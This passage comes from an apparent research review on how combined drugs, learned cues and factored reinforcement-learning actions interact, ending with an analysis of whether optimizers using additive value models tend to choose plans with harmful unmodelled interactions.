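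The dose model explained 82% of the variation for the three cancer drugs and between 85% and 93% for each of the mixtures of three or four antibiotics that Wood's team had measured. It also requires far fewer measurements. Testing every combination of ten drugs at eight doses each would take more than a billion, while the model needs only about ten for each of the 45 pairs. *Prediction of ultra-high-order antibiotic combinations based on pairwise interactions* later tested the model on mixtures of three to ten antibiotics and reports that it predicted their effects on *E. coli* well.

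### Evidence of effects beyond pairs

Tekin, White and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence and patterns of higher-order drug interactions in Escherichia coli*, reached a very different conclusion. They tested every combination of two to five drugs from a set of eight antibiotics, each at three low doses that alone would reduce growth by 1%, 5% or 10%. This gave 251 two-drug combinations, 1,512 with three drugs, 5,670 with four and 13,608 with five.

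Tekin and colleagues distinguish a net interaction, which is any departure from Bliss's prediction, from an emergent interaction, their version of a higher-order interaction, which remains after subtracting the effects of all smaller combinations. As the number of drugs increased, both kinds became more frequent, with net interactions shifting towards synergy and emergent ones towards antagonism. Tekin and colleagues conclude that ignoring higher-order effects is a mistake.

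*When more is less* describes suppression, a form of antagonism in which adding a drug helps the bacteria grow. The study covered 14 antibiotics and three strains of bacteria, and found suppression in 17% of three-drug combinations but only 5% of pairs. In 97% of the suppressive three-drug combinations, the three drugs together worked better than each drug alone but worse than at least one pair. A researcher who compared such a combination only with the single drugs would approve it without noticing that one of the drugs made it less effective.

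### Why the studies seem to disagree

For three drugs, Tekin and colleagues' emergent interaction equals the measured growth minus the growth predicted by Wood and colleagues' formula. The two teams therefore calculated the same quantity, and much of their disagreement may come from how they judged its size.

Wood and colleagues mostly measured how much of the variation in growth their formula explained, across doses from weak to strong. In their plots, they treat a departure of less than 0.1 from Bliss's prediction as approximately no interaction. Tekin and colleagues instead rescaled each interaction, to a range that normally runs from −1 to 1, and counted it if the result was above 0.5 or below −0.5. Suppose two weak drugs each leave growth at 0.90, so Bliss's rule predicts 0.81 for the pair. On the rescaled measure, a pair that leaves growth at 0.90 scores 1, and one that leaves it at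 0.855 scores 0.5. If growth falls between those values, Tekin's team would count the pair as antagonistic, but Wood's team would treat it as roughly independent because growth is within 0.1 of Bliss's prediction.

Measurement error may also be more of a problem for large combinations. A pair's interaction depends on three measured growth rates, while an emergent interaction among five drugs depends on 31. Tekin and colleagues reduced this error by repeating each experiment at least three times and using median values, but some of the increase with the number of drugs could still be noise.

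Some emergent antagonism may exist only because growth can't fall below zero. Suppose three drugs each leave growth at 0.9 and each pair leaves it at 0.4. The pair formula then predicts a growth of −0.38 for all three together. Even if the triple stops growth completely, it leaves more growth than predicted, so the emergent interaction counts as antagonistic. A doctor would have no reason to avoid such a mixture. The hidden suppression in *When more is less* is harder to explain away, because it rests on a direct comparison in which bacteria grew faster with three drugs than with two of them.

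The results are compatible if drug pairs account for most of the variation but leave many smaller errors. A model that is right on average is good enough for a researcher choosing promising mixtures for further tests. A safety check also needs to catch the rare combination with a large error, which a model can miss even if it explains most of the variation. The evidence supports measuring pairs first, because they predict a mixture's effects much better than single drugs do, and then testing the whole mixture before relying on it.

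### Three drugs in patients

All these experiments used cells in a laboratory. Negishi, Oshima and colleagues (2022), in *Possibility of Multiple Drug-Drug Interactions in Patients Treated with Statins*, say that little is known about interactions among three or more drugs in patients.

Researchers have studied a three-drug combination called the "triple whammy", which consists of a diuretic, an anti-inflammatory painkiller (an NSAID, such as ibuprofen) and a drug that lowers blood pressure by inhibiting the renin–angiotensin system. Together, the three may damage the kidneys. *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy*, a nationwide study from Japan, compared each patient's rate of acute kidney injury during treatment with the same patient's rate at other times.

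| Drugs in use | Compared with | Ratio of injury rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Blood-pressure drug | None of the three | 1.03 (0.99–1.07) |
| NSAID | None of the three | 3.32 (3.19–3.47) |
| Diuretic | None of the three | 9.89 (9.52–10.3) |
| All three | Diuretic and NSAID | 1.01 (0.86–1.19) |

The blood-pressure drug made little difference alone and no detectable difference when added to the other two. It also didn't significantly raise the rate when patients took it with only a diuretic or only an NSAID. In this study, the third drug did not produce the danger the name suggests, although the confidence interval allows for a 19% increase. Patients taking all three faced a high risk, but the diuretic and the NSAID were each associated with higher rates when taken alone, so this isn't a combination of individually harmless drugs.

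Comparing patients with themselves removes differences that stay constant, such as sex and inherited traits, but not changes in their health. Doctors often prescribe a diuretic because a patient's heart or kidneys have got worse, and that decline could explain part of the ninefold difference.

### Combinations that help

Many patients take several drugs because the combination does what no single drug can. Koizumi and Iwami describe combination therapy as the standard treatment for HIV, and list its aims as stronger antiviral effects, lower doses, fewer side effects and less drug resistance. Long-term treatment can still damage the liver, kidneys and nerves.

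The protection against resistance doesn't require any synergy. Suppose one virus particle in 10,000 can resist any given drug, and resisting one drug makes it no more likely to resist another. Only one particle in a trillion would then resist all three drugs in a mixture. The drugs are independent in Bliss's sense, yet a virus that would soon escape each of them alone has very little chance of escaping them together. The interaction is in their value to the patient, because three drugs that would each fail after a few months may be worth far more in combination than the sum of their separate values.

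Tang and colleagues likewise warn against confusing synergy with effectiveness. Two drugs can be highly synergistic and still too weak to cure anyone, while a mixture can work well because one ingredient provides all the therapeutic effect and the other reduces its side effects. Antagonism can also be useful. Tekin and colleagues cite experiments in which antagonistic pairs of antibiotics slowed the evolution of resistance because they gave an advantage to bacteria that were still vulnerable.

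When drugs are synergistic, doctors may be able to use less of each. Zimmer and colleagues used their dose model to search for a mixture of chloramphenicol, erythromycin and trimethoprim that would cut bacterial growth to a tenth. The best mixture needed half the total dose of the most effective single drug, with each dose measured relative to that drug's strength. They assumed for illustration that side effects increase with this total. The search therefore included interactions in the drugs' effect on bacteria, but not any interactions in how they might harm the patient. Zimmer and colleagues say that real use would need an accurate model of side effects.

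### How far drugs resemble other actions

Drugs are in some ways an easy case, because a pharmacist can list exactly which drugs a patient takes and at what doses, and thousands of other patients may be taking the same pair. Health authorities also collect reports when something goes wrong. Alahmari, Fatani and Ahmed (2025), in *Drug–drug interactions*, counted 167,065 reports of drug interactions in the database of the US Food and Drug Administration, of which 14,723 involved a death. A report doesn't prove that the interaction caused the harm, but it gives researchers a starting point. By contrast, a company that reorganises two departments while moving offices may never see that combination again, and nobody keeps a register of the results at other companies.

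Even this much monitoring can miss an interaction between two drugs if researchers look at one drug at a time. *Risk of hyperglycemia with different statins by type and dose* used the same database to identify which statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) have an unusually large share of reports about high blood sugar. Atorvastatin did, with a reporting odds ratio of 6.11 (1 means no association), but pravastatin did not, with a ratio of 0.75. These figures combine patients who were taking various other drugs, so they are average effects rather than the effects of each statin taken alone. If pravastatin raised blood sugar only when taken with one uncommon drug, its average would barely change.

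Drug interactions also pass through a limited number of known channels. *The Challenges of Predicting Drug-Induced QTc Prolongation in Humans* says that six enzymes metabolise more than 90% of existing drugs. A thousand drugs form 499,500 pairs, but researchers would need only 12,000 tests to check whether each drug inhibits each of the six enzymes and whether each enzyme breaks it down. The results would point to pairs like terfenadine and ketoconazole before any patient took both. They would not reveal pharmacodynamic interactions, and the same review says that those at the hERG ion channel are poorly understood. Plans in general have some comparable channels, such as a shared bank balance or a shared set of permissions, but no known short list covers nearly all of their interactions.

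Researchers can also agree more easily on what to measure when they study drug combinations. The laboratory studies reduce each result to one number, the growth or survival of cells. A plan can affect money, safety, friendships and the law at once, and people may disagree about how to weigh them. Some actions, such as resigning from a job, also don't have doses, so Loewe's rule often has no counterpart outside chemistry.

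The share of drug pairs that interact is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often other actions interact. Other actions could interact less often, because drugs are unusual in that they are chosen for their power to alter the body, and a patient's drugs all circulate in the same blood. Two errands on opposite sides of town have far fewer ways to affect each other. Interactions could be more common in plans whose steps were meant to build on one another, as in most software and most organisations.

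Wood and colleagues warn that, even among bacteria, measurements of drug pairs in one strain cannot in general predict how another strain will respond, so a researcher who wants to treat a resistant mutant has to measure the pairs again. The same problem arises when an algorithm learns to choose treatments from data on patients who differ from those it will be used to treat.

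## Animals and learning algorithms that add up component values

If a light and a tone each come just before food, a rat learns to expect food after either one. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, which *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* ranks as by far the most influential learning model of the 1970s and 80s, the rat's expectation when both come on together is the sum of what it has learned to expect from each. A learner that keeps one number per cue has the same difficulty with pairs of cues as a learner that keeps one number per action has with pairs of actions.

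### One error shared by all the cues

*How common is a common error term?* gives the rule for updating the strength V of a cue after each trial:

change in V = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

Here λ is the total strength that the food can support, ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present, and α and β are learning rates for the cue and the food. The part in brackets is the prediction error. Suppose λ is 1 and α × β is 0.2. The first time food follows the light, the light's strength rises from 0 to 0.2. The error is then 0.8, so the second time the strength rises to 0.36. With more trials it approaches 1.

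Because all the cues present share one error, what a rat learns about a cue depends on which other cues are present. If the light already has strength 1 and the experimenter adds the tone while giving the same food, the error is zero and the tone gains no strength, which psychologists call blocking. The tone's strength is then its marginal value given the light, not its value alone. The same rule could be dangerous when the outcome is harmful. Someone who learned this way and already knew that one poison kills would learn nothing about a second lethal poison from victims who had taken both.

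The model also predicts a stranger effect called overexpectation. An experimenter trains the light and the tone separately until each has strength 1, then presents them together with the usual amount of food. Their strengths sum to 2, but the food supports a total of only 1, so the error is −1 and both cues lose strength. With equal learning rates, each ends at 0.5. Rats should therefore respond less to the light after a phase in which food followed it every time. Rescorla found that they do, as *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* recounts. If the rats had expected only one portion from the pair, they would have had nothing to unlearn, so the result suggests that they were adding the values of the two cues.

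As predictors of food, the light and the tone are substitutes, like the two alarm clocks. After the joint phase, the rat's learned values are right for the pair but too low for each cue alone, as were the average effects of the two cleaners in the balanced experiment. But the model is incomplete, because it overwrites the original associations, which must have survived in some form. *Spontaneous recovery from overexpectation in an insect* points out that the lost response later returns by itself, in rats as well as insects.

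### A pattern that no sum can fit

A sum of component values can represent some pairs that have a bad outcome. If food follows the light alone but not the light and tone together, the light's value settles at 1 and the tone's at −1, so the pair sums to 0. This works because the tone never brings food by itself. In negative patterning, food follows the light alone and the tone alone, but not the two together. The light and the tone would each need a value of 1 while their sum was 0, which is impossible.

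The table shows the compromise that the Rescorla-Wagner rule settles on if the three kinds of trial are equally common and all learning rates are equal. In positive patterning, food follows only the pair.

| Problem | Food after either cue alone | Food after both | Learned strength of each cue | Prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive patterning | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Negative patterning | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

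The rule makes the same predictions for both problems, even though they are exact opposites. In positive patterning, the predictions are at least in the right order. In negative patterning, the rule predicts that the rat will expect the most food when the cues appear together, the one situation where it gets none. More training doesn't help. Making the pair more common lowers the predictions for both the pair and a single cue, but the prediction for the pair remains twice as high.

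Real animals do better than algorithms that only add up component values. According to *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning*, both humans and animals can learn negative patterning, where each cue is rewarded alone but the two together are not. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* describes this task as an early limit of coding each cue separately. An animal could succeed by following a rule that two cues at once mean no food, without learning anything about the particular pair. *When is the Rat Retrosplenial Cortex Required for Stimulus Integration?* describes a check that combines each old cue with a new one that also brings food. Rats that only count cues should respond less to these new pairs than to single cues.

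Counting cues would not help with the biconditional problem that *SSCC TD* describes. Food follows the cue pairs AB and CD, but not AC or BD. Every trial has two cues, and each cue appears equally often with and without food. The problem has the same structure as the household with two bleaches and two ammonia cleaners, where no set of danger scores could pick out the forbidden mixtures.

### Giving the pair a number of its own

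One reply is to keep the sum and add what psychologists call a unique cue, an imaginary cue that is present only when the light and the tone come on together. Values of 1 for the light, 1 for the tone and −2 for the unique cue then solve negative patterning exactly. The −2 is the interaction, 0 − 1 − 1 + 0.

John Pearce proposed a different theory, in which the animal learns about whole patterns of cues. *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning* explains that each pattern has its own strength, and that the animal's prediction is a sum of the strengths of all the patterns it knows, weighted by their similarity to the present one. If the pair counts as half similar to each cue alone, strengths of 2 for the light, 2 for the tone and −2 for the pair solve the problem. The prediction is 2 − 1 = 1 for either cue alone and −2 + 1 + 1 = 0 for both together.

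The two theories make different predictions about a larger version of the problem, in which any one or two of three cues bring the outcome but all three together don't. The three nurses' days off have the same form. People who add up the cues' values should expect the outcome more after two cues than after one, while people who judge by similarity should expect it less, because two cues are more similar to all three. *Indicators of Early and Late Processing Reveal the Importance of Within-Trial-Time* reports an experiment in which people learned to predict a medical symptom in a problem of this form. They predicted it more often after two cues than after one, which fits a sum with extra cues better than it fits Pearce's theory.

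Under both theories, an animal that has seen the light and the tone only separately expects food from the pair, even if the pair is bad. In the theory with a unique cue, that cue still has strength 0, so the prediction for the pair is 2. Pearce's theory predicts half of 1 plus half of 1, or 1, so the animal expects less food but still expects some. Extra terms let a learner represent an interaction, but it has to experience the pair to find out what the interaction is.

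### Adding up the values of treatments

Engineers have built the same sum into reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a computer learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. Many of these methods estimate a Q-function, Q(s, a), which is the total future reward to expect from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy (a rule for choosing actions). Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, consider actions that are combinations of treatments. They replace the single Q-function with a sum of one term per treatment decision:

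Q(s, a) = q₁(s, a₁) + q₂(s, a₂) + … + q_D(s, a_D)

Each term can depend on everything known about the patient but on only one of the decisions. The value assigned to a drug that raises blood pressure can therefore be higher for a patient whose pressure is low, but it can't be reduced to account for a second drug given at the same time.

Adding up component values takes far fewer numbers than listing a value for every combination. With three treatments that a doctor can give or withhold, a full table has 8 values for each state, while the sum uses only 4, a starting value and one adjustment per treatment. With ten treatments, the table has 1,024 values and the sum uses 11. Using fewer numbers makes the estimates less sensitive to chance, because every patient who received a treatment helps to estimate its adjustment, whatever else that patient received. Statisticians call this sensitivity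 variance, as distinct from bias, which is systematic error that remains however much data there is.

Tang and colleagues prove that the sum has no bias if we can describe the patient by separate summaries, one for each treatment, that meet three conditions:

- Each summary changes independently of the others and responds only to its own treatment.
- The reward is a sum of parts, each depending on one summary and its treatment.
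- The policy decides on each treatment by looking only at that treatment's summary.

The summaries must exist, but nobody needs to know what they are. The third condition is easy to overlook. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in the corner of a small grid earns a point for moving right and a point for moving up. It can make both moves at once, and a point earned one step later counts as 0.9. The moves don't affect each other. Suppose the agent's policy is to stay in the corner forever if it doesn't move on the first step, and to make the other move next if it makes only one. Staying is then worth 0, making one move first is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and making both at once is worth 2. The interaction is 2 − 1.9 − 1.9 + 0 = −1.8, and it comes entirely from what the agent does next. Two chores interact in the same way if starting either one always leads a person to do the other as well, but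 starting neither leads them to waste their day off.

The three conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Tang and colleagues construct a case that violates all of them, yet the component values still add up exactly to the value of the combination. They also derive a necessary condition, but checking it requires knowing exactly how the world responds to every action. In practice, a doctor has to judge from medical knowledge whether the treatments work by separate enough mechanisms.

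### What adding gains when data is scarce

Tang and colleagues tested the factored method on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each step, the learner can give or withhold antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. It earns 1 point if the simulated patient recovers and loses 1 point if the patient dies. The simulator only partly meets the conditions for component values to add up exactly, because antibiotics and vasopressors both affect blood pressure.

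The learners worked offline, using fixed records of past treatment without trying anything themselves. When the treatments in the records were random, the factored method did consistently better than the full one with fewer than 5,000 patient episodes. The gap narrowed with more data, and the full method eventually did better. More records reduce variance but not the bias from leaving out an interaction.

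The factored method had a more lasting advantage when the records never included the best combination for a patient's condition. The full method had no data on that combination, so it performed relatively poorly even with large samples, while the factored method could estimate the combination's value from its parts. The same inference fails for bleach and ammonia, but it worked here because the simulated treatments interact only mildly.

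Beeson, Ireland and Montana (2024), in *An Investigation of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Factorisable Action Spaces*, found a similar benefit in a maze. The agent moves by switching on any combination of 15 actuators, each of which pushes in a different direction, so it has 32,768 possible actions. They compared a learner that estimates the value of each combination separately with one that averages 15 values, one per actuator, which is the same as adding them on a different scale. As they reduced the number of recorded steps, the averaging learner lost less performance, especially with 250 steps or fewer. It also trained in 4 minutes instead of 34.

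Evidence from real patients is weaker. Tang and colleagues used hospital records of 19,287 patients with sepsis to learn doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, with five levels of each. On a scale where 100 means every patient survives for 48 hours, they estimated a score of 91.6 for the factored policy and 90.3 for the doctors' decisions. The factored policy's score has a standard error of 2.1, so the difference could easily be chance. Nobody treated patients with the learned policy, and Tang and colleagues warn that estimates of this kind have many problems. The full and factored methods differed more clearly in the fluid doses they recommended. Critically ill patients often need more than 500 millilitres, which the full method almost never recommended and the factored method recommended more often.

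### When the harmful pair is rare in the records

The simplest case that Tang and colleagues analyse is an abstract problem with two actions and only an immediate reward. Doing neither is worth 0. In the version used here, each action alone is worth 1 and both together are worth 2 + b, where b is the interaction. If b is −5, the pair is worth −3 and the best choice is to take exactly one action.

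An additive learner that has seen each of the four situations equally often will choose neither action. The sum with the smallest total squared error has a starting value of 1.25 and adds −1.5 for each action, so the learner's estimates are 1.25 for neither action, −0.25 for either one alone and −1.75 for both. As with the cleaners' average effects, the pair's harm lowers the value assigned to each component.

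The result changes completely when the records contain few examples of the pair or none.

| Records of the pair, for every 100 of each other situation | Estimate for neither | Estimate for either one | Estimate for both | Choice | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 − 1.5 = −1.75 | Neither | 0 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.85 | Both | −3 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Both | −3 |

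With no records of the pair, the learner fits everything it has seen perfectly and picks the worst option. In the middle row, the records include 10 bad results from the pair, but the 300 other results outweigh them and the learner still chooses the pair. With these rewards, it chooses the pair whenever the pair makes up less than 1 in 22 of the records and the other three situations are equally common. Collecting ten times as many records in the same proportions would not change the choice.

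With two actions and balanced data, the learner estimates the difference between doing both and doing neither exactly, so it never chooses a pair that is worse than doing nothing. At worst, it misses a point by being too cautious or by choosing a mediocre pair. But records of real decisions are seldom balanced, and people avoid combinations they know are dangerous. If doctors never prescribe two drugs together because the pair is harmful, their records will show that each drug works well alone but contain no evidence of the interaction.

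A wrong Q-function can still lead to the right choice. Tang and colleagues calculate that, with balanced data and each action worth 1, the sum picks the best option whenever the interaction b is at least −1. When both actions and their interaction are beneficial, the sum underestimates the pair's value but still ranks it first. They consider the method unsuitable when the interaction opposes the separate effects, as when two drugs each raise blood pressure but lower it together.

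They also show that small violations of the conditions can cause only a limited loss, but the limit is too loose to be much use over long periods. If each step's reward is given 99% of the weight of the one before, an error of 0.01 in the reward at each step allows a loss of 2 points, which is the entire difference between survival and death in the simulator.

### Unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts

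Learners that work from fixed records need some protection against actions they have not seen. They choose the action with the highest estimated value, which is often too high, and errors tend to be largest for actions absent from the records. Beeson and colleagues argue that factoring reduces this problem because it leaves fewer things unseen. Suppose there are three switches, and the records contain only two of the eight possible combinations, all up and all down. Those two include both positions of every switch, so a factored learner has some data on each part of all eight.

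Their argument assumes that the true values are additive. Without that assumption, having seen all the parts is no evidence that the combination is safe. Beeson and colleagues consider factoring reasonable if each part affects the reward and what happens next mostly independently, and the reward is roughly a sum over the parts. They cite strong drug interactions as a case where factoring would probably fail.

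Safeguards can also check either whole combinations or their parts. In the study of hospital patients, Tang and colleagues used a method called BCQ to stop the learner from choosing combinations that doctors rarely used. Beeson and colleagues' version of BCQ instead checks how common each part is. If many people in the records used bleach and many others used ammonia, the second check would allow using both, even if nobody had ever done so. The first check would block the mixture, but it would also block any other untried combination, however good.

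Beeson and colleagues' experiments can't show how much performance an agent loses by ignoring interactions. Most of their tasks involve controlling simulated robots, where each part of an action moves one joint. Beeson and colleagues produced the training records with agents that already valued actions as averages of separate parts, and they defined a score of 100 as the best performance those agents reached. They say the benchmark isn't intended to cover problems where factoring isn't feasible.

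### Tests built around interactions

*BraVE* (Landers, Killian and colleagues, 2024) uses an environment where ignoring interactions is penalized. An agent starts in one corner of a grid with up to 11 dimensions and has to reach the opposite corner. At each step it can move in any number of directions at once. Opposite moves cancel out, moves along different dimensions combine into a diagonal, and some diagonals end in a pit. The agent loses points at each step in proportion to its distance from the goal, and falling into a pit carries a penalty of ten times the distance from start to goal.

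Their method, also called BraVE, estimates the value of complete actions. To avoid scoring millions of them, it arranges the actions in a tree that fixes one component at a time. At each branching point, a neural network estimates the value of the current action and the best value available further along each branch. The search stops when no branch has a higher estimate than the current action. The tree contains only combinations that occur in the records, which in the largest environment were 8,927 of more than 4 million, or about 0.2%.

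The table shows average scores in eight dimensions, where the agent has 65,536 possible actions. IQL is a general-purpose method that doesn't factor actions. Pits are only in the interior of the grid, so there is always a safe path along the edge.

| Interior positions with pits | BraVE | Factored method | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −8.2 | −24.4 | −27.0 |
| 10% | −16.9 | −140.4 | −88.1 |
| 50% | −54.8 | −902.6 | −106.4 |
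| 100% | −41.6 | −1,131.4 | −112.4 |

When every interior position is a pit, the agent's first step involves an extreme higher-order interaction. The agent can safely move towards the goal in any one of the eight dimensions, or in any seven at once, because it stays on the edge of the grid, but moving in all eight drops it into a pit.

The factored method's score of −1,131.4 in that environment is far worse than the penalty of about −113 for falling into a pit. It equals the score of an agent that makes no progress from the starting corner for 100 steps, and it did not vary between runs, so the factored agent seems to have got stuck instead of falling in. If so, it made the same kind of mistake as the learner with balanced data that chose neither action. IQL's score of −112.4 is close to the penalty for falling in at once.

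In Landers and colleagues' environment with over four million actions, the other methods' losses were only about three to four times BraVE's. Ratios of 20 or more appear in smaller environments with pits, so the results don't support their summary claim of an improvement of up to 20 times in environments with over four million actions. Ratios of scores are also a poor measure here, because adding the same bonus to every run would change the ratios but not the differences between the methods' scores. The table is still strong evidence that a factored method can fail badly when interactions matter, although the environment was built to make them matter.

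Restricting BraVE to combinations that appear in the records doesn't fully explain its results. Landers and colleagues gave another learner the same restriction and a similar training objective, but no tree, and it failed to learn an effective policy. They acknowledge that the restriction makes it difficult for BraVE to handle good combinations that are missing from the records. The factored method found such combinations in the sepsis simulator.

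An appendix to the paper explains how a factored learner can go wrong even in a small grid. To value a diagonal move up and left, it adds a value based on the position above to a value based on the position to the left, although the diagonal leads to neither. If each value were 8 points, the sum would be 16, but the reward for reaching the goal is only 10. In overexpectation, the food that arrives corrects a sum that is too high. Q-learning, however, compares each estimate partly with its own estimates for the next step, so an inflated value can raise the estimates for earlier steps and keep growing.

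### Learning the choice instead of the value

In *SAINT*, Landers, Killian and colleagues (2026) change the policy, which chooses the action, rather than the value function. Their network first represents each component of the action separately, then uses attention, a technique from language models, to make each component's representation depend on the others. They compared it with a factored policy that handles the components independently.

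In the 12-dimensional version of the grid, with pits in every interior position, SAINT scored −19.7 and the factored policy −54.8. The factored policy failed much less badly than the factored value method did in eight dimensions. The two experiments differ in several ways, but one likely reason is that these agents learned by acting, so they could try bad combinations and learn from the results. An agent that learns from fixed records may never see those combinations.

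On simulated robots, where the agents did learn from fixed records, the difference between the policies was smaller.

| Task | Factored policy | SAINT |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruped walking | 835.2 | 851.5 |
| Cheetah running | 629.6 | 676.1 |
| Humanoid standing | 594.1 | 676.5 |
| Finger spinning an object | 692.3 | 809.6 |
| Dog trotting | 415.2 | 586.1 |

Joints on one body depend on each other, yet treating them as independent often works tolerably well. The factored policy, which does this, reached 98% of SAINT's score for the quadruped but only 71% for the dog, which has 38 components to control. In a test with traffic lights, SAINT took about a third longer to train, but it matched the factored policy's final performance in less than a third of the time the factored policy needed.

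SAINT is also limited, because it draws each component of the action separately after its network has processed the situation. Landers and colleagues say this loses no modelling capacity, but that is true only if the policy doesn't need to randomise over combinations. If a policy draws two actions separately and takes each half the time, it will take both a quarter of the time. It can always avoid the pair by settling permanently on one action, but not while choosing randomly between the two. The factored policy also draws each component separately, so SAINT's advantage probably comes from learning good choices more easily, not from expressing joint choices that the factored policy can't.

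### Adding a few interactions back

Tang and colleagues suggest keeping the sum and adding a correction that depends on the whole combination, perhaps limited to pairs or triples. This correction is the same idea as the psychologists' unique cue. Ten treatments that a doctor can give or withhold would need 45 pair terms as well as the 11 numbers in the sum, still far fewer than the 1,024 needed to give every combination its own value. Designers can also build in drug interactions that pharmacologists already know.

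Tang and colleagues propose penalising large corrections to keep variance low, so that a correction moves away from zero only if the records contain enough evidence for it. This is sensible when most interactions are small. But if a harmful pair never occurs in the records, the penalty holds its correction at zero, and the learner values the pair as the sum of its parts.

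## Whether optimizers seek out combinations with unmodelled interactions

Overrating a harmful pair does no damage until someone acts on the estimate. An optimizer is any process that searches many candidates and picks the one its value model scores highest, whether it is a planning program or a person comparing holidays. An unmodelled interaction is one that exists in the world but is missing from the value model. A simple argument suggests that optimizers seek such interactions out:

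1. The value model leaves out some interactions.
2. Some of these interactions are harmful.
3. The optimizer picks the combination with the highest estimate.
4. So the optimizer tends to pick combinations with harmful unmodelled interactions.

### The gap in the argument

The premises can all be true while the conclusion is false. A plan's true value is its estimate plus the value of everything the model leaves out. If that omitted value is unrelated to the estimate, harmful interactions are as common among plans with low estimates as among plans with high ones.

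Suppose ten plans have estimated values of 1 to 10 points, and each has a 10% chance of a hidden interaction that reduces its value by 20 points. This risk lowers every plan's expected value by 2 points, so the plan with the highest estimate is worth 8 on average and the one with the lowest is worth −1. Picking the highest estimate is still the best policy, and it leads to a hidden loss 10% of the time, as often as picking a plan at random.

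The search here exposes its user to unmodelled interactions but does not select for them. A hiker who always takes the path with the best view will step on some wasps' nests, but no more than other hikers if nests are equally common on every path. The conclusion holds only if plans with high estimates contain more harmful interactions than other plans, or worse ones.

### Why the optimizer's curse is different

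Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that picking the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment when the estimates contain random errors, even if they are right on average. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option will be worth 0.85 less than its estimate on average. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

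The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ. The original paper overstated how quickly this happens because of a simulation error. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives new figures for three options.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of picking the best option | Expected disappointment | Figure in the 2006 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
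| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.00 |

A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows that the curse can also make a worse option look best. One box holds 50 gold coins, as its label states. Nine others hold 45 each, but random errors have given them labels from 36 to 60. Anyone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins. To correct for this, Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with prior knowledge, which pulls uncertain high estimates down before anyone chooses.

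High estimates tend to contain large random errors, because such an error raises the estimate without changing the true value. The optimizer's curse doesn't automatically extend to omitted interactions, which change the true value but not the estimate. Smith and Winkler make the underlying distinction in a passage that another comment quotes. The curse affects estimates that are right on average among options with the same true value, but not estimates that are right on average among options with the same *estimate*.

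Adding up component values can weaken the curse. Beeson and colleagues used a maze with 15 switches. A learner that values each of the 32,768 combinations separately picks the largest of 32,768 estimates. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the largest error averages about 4.1. A learner that averages 15 separate values picks the better of only two positions for each switch. The larger of two such errors averages 0.56, so the mean of 15 of them also averages 0.56. This comparison assumes that the errors are equally large in both methods and that the true values have no interactions.

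*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several corrections for the curse in randomized experiments and found that none was best in every case. The uncorrected estimate did best when the treatments differed greatly, and a data-splitting method did best when they were similar. Correcting the estimates for single treatments would not reveal an interaction between two treatments that nobody had combined.

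### Plans that keep growing

In an additive model, the highest-scoring plan includes every action with a positive value, so it is usually large, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of actions. Suppose 20 actions are worth 1 point each, and each pair has a 2% chance of an interaction that subtracts 10 points. The average loss is then 0.2 points per pair.

| Actions in the plan | Estimated value | Pairs | Expected loss from pairs | Expected value | Chance of at least one harmful pair |
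|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2% |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 18% |
| 11 | 11 | 55 | 11 | 0 | 67% |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 38 | −18 | 98% |

The optimizer picks the plan with all 20 actions, which has the highest estimate and the lowest expected value. This plan contains 190 harmful pairs, four times the average of 47.5 for a plan that includes each action by coin toss. The number of larger combinations grows even faster with the number of actions. Triples, for example, increase from 10 with five actions to 1,140 with 20.

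If n actions are each worth v points and the average loss per pair is c, the expected value of doing all of them is

nv − c × n(n − 1)/2

This is highest for five or six actions in the example. Someone who doesn't know which pairs are harmful could therefore still choose a much better plan by subtracting the average loss of 0.2 points for each pair. If a rule fixes the number of actions in advance, size doesn't affect the choice, because every candidate plan has the same number of pairs.

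The calculation also depends on harmful interactions outweighing helpful ones. If each pair also had a 2% chance of an interaction worth +10, the full plan would have an expected value of 20, matching the additive model's estimate, although its value would still be below zero about 18% of the time. Whether harm outweighs help varies between fields, but one reason to expect it is that benefits often have a ceiling. For example, a bathroom can only get so clean, but an accident in it can kill someone.

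### Combinations that people avoid

When people avoid combinations they know are harmful, they also create a link between high estimates and hidden harm among untried combinations.

Suppose 1,000 pairs of actions have a low sum of component values and 1,000 have a high sum, and 50 pairs in each group are harmful. People avoid all the harmful pairs. They carry out 90% of the harmless high-sum pairs, because those are worth doing, but only 10% of the harmless low-sum pairs.

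| Sum of component values | Harmless pairs people carry out | Harmless pairs nobody has tried | Harmful pairs, all untried | Harmful share of untried pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 855 | 50 | 5.5% |
| High | 855 | 95 | 50 | 34.5% |

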